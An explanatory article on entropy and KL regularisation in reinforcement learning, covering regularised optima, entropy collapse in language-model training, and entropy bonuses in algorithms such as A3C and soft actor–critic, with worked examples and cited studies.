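# Entropy and KL regularisation in reinforcement learning: exploration, convergence and collapse

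## What do entropy and KL penalties do to a policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Entropy regularisation and KL (Kullback–Leibler) regularisation are two common additions to this scheme. Entropy regularisation adds a term that favours randomness in the program's choices. KL regularisation subtracts a term that grows as the program's behaviour moves away from some other behaviour, often its own before training started. Both ideas come from control theory, and most of the recent evidence about them comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

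### Policy, reward and advantage

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. Many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models.

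Under that simplification, suppose a model can give three answers to a question. Answer A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are right and each earn 1. Before training, the model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, so its average reward is 0.4.

The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that situation. In the example A has an advantage of −0.4, while B and C each have +0.6. Policy gradient methods, the standard family of algorithms for language models, use these numbers directly. Writing π for the policy and θ for its adjustable parameters, the update is

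```
change in θ  ∝  E[ advantage(a) · ∇θ log π(a) ],   with a sampled from π
```

where E means an average and ∇θ log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of a fastest. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The samples come from the policy itself, so at the start of training B gets its push three times as often as C, although the two answers are equally good.

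Practical algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict future reward and measures advantages against that prediction. It also calculates the ratio of each action's new probability to its probability when the sample was drawn, and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a narrow band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its original form, adds a KL penalty.

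### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is the average of minus the log probability of the policy's own choices:

```
H(π) = − Σ π(a) log π(a)
```

A deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice, has entropy zero. A uniform policy has the largest possible entropy, which for three answers is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. The untrained model in the example has entropy 0.90.

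For language models, researchers usually measure entropy at each next token and then average. This is convenient, but it doesn't measure the variety of complete answers. A model can vary its wording a lot and still reach the same solution every time. Taricco (2026), in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists token entropy and response diversity separately for this reason, and warns that high token entropy need not mean useful exploration.

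KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

```
KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )
```

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not strictly a distance because it is asymmetric, which matters a good deal in practice. A KL regulariser penalises the trained policy, π, for diverging from a reference policy, π_ref. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over samples from the trained policy, while forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over samples from the reference policy.

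If a policy never gives answer A, gives B 75% of the time and gives C 25% of the time, its reverse KL from the reference, the untrained model, is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Its forward KL is infinite, because the reference gives A 60% of the time and the policy never does. Reverse KL penalises a policy for giving answers that the reference rarely gives, while forward KL penalises it for failing to give answers that the reference often gives.

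Language-model training usually uses the reverse KL penalty, partly for convenience, since the training loop already samples from the policy and only has to score those samples under the reference. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of example texts, minimises the forward KL from the distribution of those texts to the model, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook.

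### The regularised objective and its optimum

KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

```
J(π) = E[ r(a) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),   with a sampled from π
```

Here r is the reward and β, the regularisation strength, sets how heavily divergence is penalised relative to reward. Many authors call β the temperature. The solution depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β from one paper means little without the scale of that paper's rewards.

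This objective has an exact solution:

```
π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z
```

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To build the optimum, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. Lambert's name for it is the reward-tilted reference.

The proof takes a few lines. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log π*(a) − β log π_ref(a) + β log Z. Put that into the objective in place of r(a). The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

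```
J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)
```

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only policy that maximises the objective, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its reverse KL from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already proved the equivalence that the identity expresses.

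At β = 1, the rewards multiply the probabilities of B and C by e, about 2.72, and leave A's unchanged. The weights for A, B and C are then 0.6, 0.82 and 0.27, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.36, 0.48, 0.16). At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e to the tenth power, about 22,000, and A's probability falls almost to zero. The table also shows the optimal policies when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

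| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 1) | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

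At β = 1 the policy still gives the wrong answer more than a third of the time. This results from the objective, not from a failure of training. A policy that gave only right answers, in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25, would get the full reward of 1, but subtracting its KL penalty of 0.92 would leave a score of 0.08. The regularised optimum scores 0.52, and even the untrained model scores 0.40. The regularised optimum generally differs from the policy that maximises reward alone, and a strong enough penalty makes the difference large.

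KL regularisation also has no fixed effect on entropy. At β = 1 it leaves the policy more random than the reference, because the reward takes probability from the reference's favourite answer and evens things out. At β = 0.1 the policy ends up less random than it began. Whether entropy rises or falls depends on where the reference placed its probability and where the rewards are. (B and C also keep their original ratio of three to one, which has consequences for variety.)

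The zeros in the table are rounded. The exponential is never zero, so any answer the reference can produce keeps some probability at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this fact to argue that KL regularisation prevents collapse onto a few answers. The statement is mathematically correct, but the remaining probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, answer A appears about once in 15,000 samples. Conversely, an answer with no probability under the reference has none at the optimum, however high its reward.

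The exponential form is specific to the reverse KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that under a forward KL penalty, the optimal probability of each answer is β · π_ref(a) / (λ − r(a)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the choice of penalty makes little difference at β = 1. At β = 0.1, A has a probability of about 0.06 under the forward penalty, roughly 800 times its probability under the reverse penalty.

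A training algorithm can approach this optimum without using the formula. It can subtract the penalty from each sampled answer's reward to get an adjusted reward, r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and then run an ordinary policy gradient. If training starts from the reference, the adjustment is initially zero. As B and C become more common, their adjusted rewards fall, while A's rises. At the optimum for β = 1, all three answers have the same adjusted reward, 0.52, so none has an advantage over the others and the policy stops changing.

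When an action affects later situations, the same formula holds in each situation, with the reward replaced by a long-run value that includes both future rewards and future penalties. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives this version and bounds the loss from regularisation. With a uniform reference, the regularised optimum falls short of the unregularised one by at most β times the effective number of steps times the log of the number of actions. For one choice among three answers at β = 0.1, that is at most 0.11. Over a hundred such steps, the bound rises to 11, so a β that is harmless in a short task may not be harmless in a long one.

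### How a KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of reverse KL gives

```
−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)
```

So a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for choosing actions that are likely under the reference. If the reference is uniform over n actions, every log π_ref(a) equals −log n, so the sum is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Only the entropy bonus is left. The entropy-bonus rows of the table therefore follow from the same formula with π_ref set to one third for each answer. The bonus treats B and C alike because the uniform reference gives them the same probability.

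Both parts of the split are needed. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) compared a full KL penalty with a simpler scheme that only added the reference's log probability to the reward. The simpler scheme has a deterministic optimum. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the scores would be −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −1.30 for C, so the best policy would always answer B. Adding the entropy term spreads probability back over the other answers.

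Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Taricco reserves "entropy regularisation" mainly for entropy terms and "KL regularisation" for terms relative to another distribution, a sensible rule that not everyone follows. The phrase "penalising entropy" is more confusing. Read literally, it means discouraging randomness, but some writers use it for any entropy term, including one that keeps a policy random. From here on, an entropy bonus always rewards higher entropy and an entropy penalty always discourages it.

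### Penalties toward the previous policy

Many algorithms use the policy from one update earlier, rather than a fixed policy, as the reference in a KL penalty. This penalty limits the size of each update and need not move the optimum, whereas an entropy bonus or a penalty toward a fixed reference does move it, as the table shows.

The three answers show why. Applying the formula to the untrained model at β = 1 gives (0.36, 0.48, 0.16), as before. If each new policy becomes the reference for the next round, every round multiplies the odds of the right answers against A by another factor of e. After ten rounds the policy is (0.00, 0.75, 0.25), which would require β = 0.1 with a fixed reference, and further rounds bring the average reward arbitrarily close to 1. The penalty is equally strong in every round, but it is measured from the previous policy instead of the untrained model.

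*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) established this for problems with many steps. It showed that the exact version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits the KL divergence between successive policies, converges to the policy with the highest reward. The paper also reported a small experiment on a grid where three locations gave rewards of 5, 50 and 200, and the largest reward was the hardest to reach. Methods with a moving reference, or with a penalty that weakened over time, occasionally found the best route at intermediate penalty strengths, while a method with a fixed uniform reference and fixed strength never found it at any strength tested.

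The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. The program had to learn the layout of the grid as it went, so a failure could come from poor exploration as well as from a displaced optimum. The proof, for its part, assumes exact updates, which neural networks do not make. (How fast such methods converge is a further question.)

A single training run can use both kinds of KL control. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this double regularisation, where PPO's clipping keeps each update small and a separate KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Stating only that a run "used KL regularisation" therefore leaves out which policy the model was kept close to.

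The strength β can also change during training. In the first work to train language models on human preferences, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per update to meet it. Soft actor–critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control, can also strengthen its entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a target. In such runs the designer chooses the amount of divergence or randomness, and the algorithm adjusts β to produce it.

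### Regularised control as inference

The formula for the regularised optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Control as inference treats finding the optimum as Bayesian updating. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r). Rewards must be zero or negative for exp(r) to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them doesn't change the optimum. With the example's rewards shifted to −1, 0 and 0, the evidence that the step was optimal has likelihood 0.37 under A and 1 under B or C. Updating the prior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on that evidence gives (0.36, 0.48, 0.16), the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1.

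The match is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. This is true of language models, where an action appends a token to the text. When outcomes are partly random, conditioning on a good result produces a policy that relies on good luck. Levine describes a modified version that keeps the environment's transition probabilities unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues concluded from the Bayesian reading that the KL term makes language model training work. They argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this training, because maximising reward alone drives a model toward a handful of top-scoring texts. They conceded that their account did not explain some regularities in real training runs and gave little help in choosing settings such as β. Their account also applies only when training includes the KL penalty, which has become less common since they wrote.

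### From control theory to language models

Ronald Williams and Jing Peng used entropy terms in policy search as early as 1991. In the late 2000s Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen, Brian Ziebart and others developed maximum-entropy and KL control, in which an agent maximises reward while staying random or close to some default behaviour. Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it as the reference, and based the reward on rules of music theory. They also used the method to generate candidate drug molecules. The same arrangement then became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that model with a program that checks whether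 an answer is right, for example by running code. Many RLVR recipes set β, the KL coefficient, to zero. According to Lambert's lecture, the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use no KL penalty toward a reference model, and instead limit how far the policy drifts from the version that generated its training samples.

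## Why does a policy lose its randomness when trained on reward alone?

A policy learns only from the answers it produces. When a likely answer is right, training reinforces it more often because the policy produces it more often, and it becomes even more likely. In the three-answer example, B and C are equally good, but B starts out three times as likely as C. Training on reward alone increases that ratio, while a KL penalty toward the starting model keeps it unchanged.

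We can see how fast by treating the model as a softmax policy. Each answer has an adjustable score, its logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. On average, a policy gradient step of size η changes an answer's logit by η times the answer's probability times its advantage. B and C have the same advantage, but B has three times the probability, so its logit rises three times as fast. If training follows these average changes in very small steps, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.03, 0.91 and 0.06 by the time it is right 97% of the time. B is then 14 times as common as C, and the gap keeps widening, although both earn the same reward.

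Entropy first rises from 0.90 to about 0.98 as the wrong favourite, A, becomes less likely. It then falls, reaching 0.37 at the 97% mark.

### The entropy change in one step

A formula gives the direction of each step. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it by treating entropy as a function of the logits z and keeping only first-order terms:

```
ΔH ≈ − Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),   with a sampled from π
```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the likelier actions get the larger logit increases. Substituting the average policy gradient step for Δz gives

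```
ΔH ≈ − η · E[ π(a) · adv(a) · L(a) ],   where L(a) = log π(a) + H(π)
```

Here adv(a) is the advantage, and L(a) is the centred log probability (the log probability minus its average), which is positive for likely actions and negative for rare ones. Entropy therefore falls when likely actions do better than average or rare ones do worse, and rises in the opposite cases.

The table applies the formula to the untrained model under two rewards. Each contribution is π(a)² · adv(a) · L(a), where one factor of π(a) comes from the formula and the other from the averaging.

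| Answer | Probability | L | Advantage if only A earns 1 | Contribution | Advantage if only C earns 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.056 | −0.1 | −0.014 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.31 | −0.6 | 0.017 | −0.1 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.40 | −0.6 | 0.008 | 0.9 | −0.013 |
| Sum | | | | 0.081 | | −0.024 |

Rewarding only A, the model's most likely answer, lowers entropy by about 0.081η, while rewarding only C, its least likely, raises entropy by about 0.024η. The rise is smaller than the fall because the model seldom samples C and so seldom reinforces it. The formula is an approximation for small steps. A full step with η = 1 lowers entropy by 0.095 when only A is rewarded and raises it by 0.024 when only C is rewarded.

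Neural networks complicate this, because an update that makes one token likelier also shifts the probabilities of others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version:

```
ΔH ≈ − η · E[ adv(a) · L(a′) · u(a)·u(a′) ],   with a and a′ sampled independently from π
```

where u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the network's parameters. The simpler formula follows, up to a constant factor, if the gradients of different actions don't overlap. In a real network they do.

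Neither formula makes collapse inevitable, but language models tend towards it because pretraining has usually made right answers more likely than wrong ones. The product of advantage and L is then positive on average, and reward training sharpens a distribution that already favoured right answers.

### A law linking entropy to reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy and test performance move together closely enough to fit with one equation. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. The equation is

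```
R = −a · exp(H) + b
```

where R is the score on held-out problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%. For a given model size the constants were the same whichever algorithm did the training, and they varied with size regularly enough to extrapolate from small models to larger ones.

Entropy can't go below zero, so the equation implies that the score can't exceed b − a. A developer could estimate that limit within the first few dozen training steps. On this reading, a model gains performance by losing entropy, and it stops improving when the entropy runs out.

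However, the fit comes from runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up, so it may not apply to other runs. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on competition problems. In one run they used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep entropy near its starting value. That run reached an average accuracy of 34.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 31.4% for an otherwise similar run whose entropy collapsed. So the ceiling, if there is one, seems to come from the training method and not from the model itself.

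The direction of cause is also open to question. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of complete answers into parts. With ρ for accuracy,

```
H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(right answers) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong answers)
```

where h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome and never exceeds log 2. In their measurements, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones. Suppose the two entropies are 120 and 40. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% then lowers the total by 48, without any loss of variety among the right answers. The total falls almost in a straight line as accuracy rises, and at low entropies Cui and colleagues' curve is nearly a straight line too. Part of the "price" may therefore be a side effect of making fewer mistakes.

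Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, later derived the law approximately. They assume training moves the policy along the family π_ref(a) · exp(λ r(a)) / Z as λ grows from 0 to 1/β, so each intermediate policy is the regularised optimum for some larger β. With rewards of 0 and 1, the divergence KL(π*‖π) from the final policy to the current one depends only on their accuracies. If the final accuracy is 1, the divergence equals −log R. Its exponential is 1/R, which is close to 2 − R when R is near 1. To obtain the law, Tan and Hong then replace the divergence with the current entropy minus a constant, using an approximation from Cui and colleagues' own theory.

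This derivation is suggestive, but its assumptions are strong. Its approximations hold only when accuracy is already close to its final value, whereas the empirical fit works from the first steps. It also assumes perfect final accuracy, so it can't account for a ceiling below 100%. The law fails in the three-answer example, even on the path that Tan and Hong assume. Going from the reference to the optimum at β = 1 raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.64, but it also raises entropy from 0.90 to 1.01. The law holds only if the model's most probable answers are mostly right to begin with.

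### Testing the covariance account

Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance term matched the observed entropy changes exactly and stayed mostly positive during training. Jin and colleagues later reran several of Cui's experiments and found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy change, but Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a nearly perfect fit.

| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
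|---|---|---|
| Covariance of log probability with | the advantage, with and without the factor π(a) | the actual change in logits |
| Interval | one training step to the next | one saved checkpoint to the next, four intervals per run |
| Runs | five training set-ups, one model | eleven runs, six algorithms, two model sizes |
| Result | rank correlations "generally small" | R² of 0.937 over 44 intervals, right direction in 42 |

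The two groups tested different steps in the argument. Yu and colleagues measured how the logits changed across the whole vocabulary and used those changes to predict the change in entropy. This tests the first formula above, which follows from calculus and should hold for small changes whatever their cause. Their result is informative because the formula also held between checkpoints far apart in training, with a median error of 12.7%.

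Jin and colleagues tried to predict the entropy change from advantages. Their prediction also relies on the second step of the derivation, where the logits move in proportion to probability times advantage. This is true of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which the theory assumes, but language-model training normally uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update according to its past gradients. They suggested that this mismatch caused their weak correlations, which is plausible, but they did not repeat the runs with SGD to check. Both quantities also fluctuated a lot from step to step, and this noise would weaken a correlation even without the mismatch.

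So the two results are compatible, because the entropy change can be predicted from how the logits moved but not, for single steps, from the advantages.

Over a whole run, the sign of the advantages affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and its entropy ended at 0.015. A copy trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages ended at 0.88. Most sampled tokens are already likely, so positive advantages mostly raise the probability of likely tokens, and negative advantages mostly lower it.

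### Repeated updates and narrow data

Generating samples takes a lot of compute, so many training programs make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the remaining samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch under standard clipping and found final entropies of 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018. When they raised the upper clipping limit, entropy rose instead of falling, and extra updates made it rise faster. Extra updates therefore seem to amplify whichever trend entropy is already following.

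Petrenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern. GRPO, which went through each batch twice in their set-up, lost nearly 90% of its entropy. An algorithm that used each batch for a single update lost considerably less, but it also differed from GRPO in other ways.

Narrow training data also reduces a policy's entropy. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, final entropy fell from 0.118 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

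### Rounding errors

Clipping affects entropy too. The upper limit lowers entropy by stopping good but rare actions from gaining probability quickly, while the lower limit raises it by protecting bad but rare actions from losing probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports both effects. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a case where the one-step formula implies constant entropy, but the measured entropy changed in a way that depended on clipping.

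Petrenko and colleagues traced one hidden source of imbalance to number formats. Common training software rounds log probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. It then calculates the ratio of new to old probability as the exponential of the difference between two rounded numbers. Upward and downward errors are equally likely, but the exponential curves upward, so an upward error raises the ratio more than an equal downward error lowers it, and the calculated ratio is too high on average. Good actions then reach the upper limit too early and bad actions reach the lower limit too late, both of which reduce entropy.

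The average bias is tiny, though. For a token with probability 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values of the log probability are about 0.03 apart, which biases the ratio by roughly 0.01% on average. The usual clipping limits are 20% above and below a ratio of 1. So small a bias seems unlikely to cause a collapse alone, although errors on individual tokens can be as large as 3%.

The experimental evidence is stronger. With rounding, more tokens hit the upper limit and fewer hit the lower one than in a full-precision calculation. Petrenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require using software tools, with DAPO, a GRPO variant that raises the upper limit. Entropy collapsed at first, but rose rapidly after they removed the rounding and switched training to float16, a 16-bit format with more digits and a smaller range. They made both changes together, and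 float16 also reduces discrepancies between the software that generates samples and the software that trains on them. The result therefore doesn't isolate the ratio bias, but it does suggest that some reported collapses were partly caused by numerical error.

### Random drift over long runs

The one-step formula describes the average update. Real updates use a finite batch, which adds noise, and Huang and colleagues argue that this noise lowers entropy even if it averages to zero.

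Suppose a policy gives two equally good answers with probability 0.5 each, so its entropy is 0.693. One batch happens to contain more of the first answer and moves the policy to (0.6, 0.4), though a batch with more of the second was equally likely and would have moved it to (0.4, 0.6). The average of the two outcomes is still (0.5, 0.5), but the entropy is 0.673 in both. The next batch is sampled from the shifted policy, so nothing pulls the probabilities back towards 0.5, and the entropy losses accumulate. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can vanish from a small population by chance.

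Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, where every sample gets a reward of 1. No answer has an advantage over any other, so the one-step formula gives no change in entropy. Expected entropy still falls, provided entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update (its graph curves downward).

They also gave every sample a reward of −1. The drift theory predicts that entropy still falls on average, with many small rises and a few large drops. One would expect it to rise, because likely answers are now penalised most often, which reverses the feedback loop. They did observe unusually pronounced drops.

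The evidence is less direct for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the experiments, advantage estimators that reduce noise also slowed the loss of entropy, while reaching a similar final training reward. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much of a typical collapse comes from drift and how much from the feedback loop.

### What collapse costs

The most immediate effect of collapse is that learning stops. If the policy gives the same wrong answer to a problem every time, every advantage in that problem's GRPO group is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

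Losing randomness also makes it less useful to sample several answers. Researchers measure pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@64 of practically 100%. If it collapses so that it always solves one problem and never the other, pass@1 stays at 50% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

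Losses in practice are smaller. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the GTPO algorithm drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model's single most likely answer from 48.6% to 61.0%, but pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Plain GRPO left pass@64 almost unchanged at 93.0%. When correct solutions were grouped by strategy, every trained model's solutions were spread over fewer strategies than the untrained model's. The experiments used one random seed and one model family.

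In Jin and colleagues' experiments, lower entropy did not always come with lower pass@k. Going from one update per batch to four lowered the Qwen model's entropy and cut its average pass@64 on mathematics from 74.4% to 71.3%, still above the untrained model's 68.4%. On coding and instruction-following, which the training did not include, pass@64 fell below the untrained model's 55.3% in both runs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the extra updates also lowered entropy, but pass@64 on mathematics rose from 53.7% to 57.4%.

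The effect of training without a KL penalty may depend on how hard the problems are. Huang and colleagues trained models for 20 passes over a mathematics dataset. Without the penalty, the models were more accurate on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on a much harder set.

Collapse can also make later training less effective. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on contest mathematics and then on AppWorld, and in the opposite order. Models that had collapsed under GRPO did much worse in the second stage than models that had kept their entropy. The timing of the loss also mattered, since runs with low entropy throughout scored worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally.

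A model's confidence also becomes a less reliable sign that its answer is right. After GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between those probabilities narrowed.

But high entropy does not guarantee useful exploration. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on post-training, describes a run whose entropy stayed up while its accuracy fluctuated. Yu and colleagues found that failed answers generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, even on the same questions, so a policy can keep its entropy high by staying uncertain in the answers it gets wrong.

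## Does an entropy bonus make an agent explore better?

An entropy bonus keeps an agent trying different actions, which can stop it from settling on a mediocre policy too early. It doesn't guide the agent towards anything it hasn't tried. The claim that it improves exploration comes from experiments on games and simulated robots, where much of the evidence shows that the bonus makes optimisation easier rather than improving the agent's search.

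Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) reported in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adding the policy's entropy to A3C's objective improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to poor deterministic policies. A3C is an algorithm that learned Atari games and 3D mazes. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the reported improvement in exploration as an informal observation.

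### Entropy now and entropy later

A3C adds an entropy term to the loss at each state the agent visits. The term makes the policy more random in that state, but does not reward actions for leading to more randomness later. Other algorithms count entropy as part of the reward, so they also favour actions that lead to states with many good options.

Suppose a left door leads to a room with one exit and a right door leads to a room with eight, and every exit earns the same reward. If entropy is only a loss term, the agent chooses each door half the time. If entropy counts as future reward, the right room is worth an extra β log 8. The agent chooses the right door eight times out of nine, whatever the value of β, because the regularised optimum makes all nine routes equally likely.

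Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, compared the two versions on Atari games. Counting future entropy gave the same or possibly better scores, even though they had tuned the other settings for the loss-term version.

Schulman and colleagues also suggested that an entropy bonus might help for a reason unrelated to exploration. The bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform policy by a constant β log n per step, where n is the number of actions. This constant makes no difference when every episode has the same length, but in a game it rewards the agent for surviving longer. Compared with standard Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, the version with the entropy bonus did slightly better and the version with the KL penalty did worse. All versions chose random actions equally often, so the constant might explain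 the benefit, but they ran each version only twice per game.

### Soft actor–critic

The best-known algorithm that counts future entropy is soft actor–critic (SAC). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe a policy network, the actor, and a second network, the critic, that estimates the long-run value Q of each action. The values follow two equations:

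```
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]
V(s)    = E[ Q(s, a) − β log π(a|s) ],   with a sampled from π
```

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. V is called the soft value because it includes the entropy of the policy in that state and, through Q, in all later states. The actor moves towards the policy proportional to exp(Q/β), and the critic then estimates the values of the new policy.

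A single β rarely suits a whole training run, because the rewards an agent collects change as it improves. SAC can instead adjust β to keep average entropy near a target, using gradient descent on

```
J(β) = β · ( H(π) − H_target )
```

β falls when entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. Only the average entropy has to meet the target, so the policy can be precise where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) still includes a learned β in its standard version of SAC.

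On simulated robots, SAC performed about as well as other algorithms on easy tasks and clearly better on hard ones. It also trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world practice. Haarnoja and colleagues partly credit better exploration, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of entropy. SAC also reuses old experience, which PPO largely discards, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overrating actions.

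### Smoother landscapes

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) tested whether entropy helps even when the agent doesn't have to discover anything. They used a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated the policy gradient exactly from the rules of the grid instead of sampling the agent's experience, so the calculation included the larger reward from the start. About 25% of runs still ended with a suboptimal policy, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and reduced it over time.

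To find out why, they examined the objective around the trained policies. They nudged the parameters θ a small distance α in a random direction d, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compared the values of the objective O:

```
O(θ + αd) − O(θ − αd)          ≈  2α · (slope along d)
O(θ + αd) + O(θ − αd) − 2·O(θ) ≈  α² · (curvature along d)
```

Repeating this in many directions shows whether a policy sits on a peak, a slope or a plateau. Without entropy, the poor policy was on a plateau, and a valley of worse policies separated it from the good one. With entropy added, many directions from the same point led uphill.

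They then trained simulated robots and set the policy's randomness directly through σ, the standard deviation of its actions. On Hopper and Walker, two legged robots, the best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. Policies trained with more randomness also ended with two to eight times the reward of those trained with less, measured with the randomness switched off. The curvature fluctuated less during their training, which would explain why larger learning rates were safe. On HalfCheetah, a mechanically similar task, σ barely affected the curvature and all the policies reached similar final rewards.

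The grid result is the clearest evidence that entropy can help optimisation without improving search. In the robot experiments, Ahmed and colleagues estimated gradients from samples, so trying a wider range of actions may also have helped. Their policies had only hundreds of parameters, and they warn that random nudges to the parameters could miss important directions in larger networks.

### Random actions are not directed exploration

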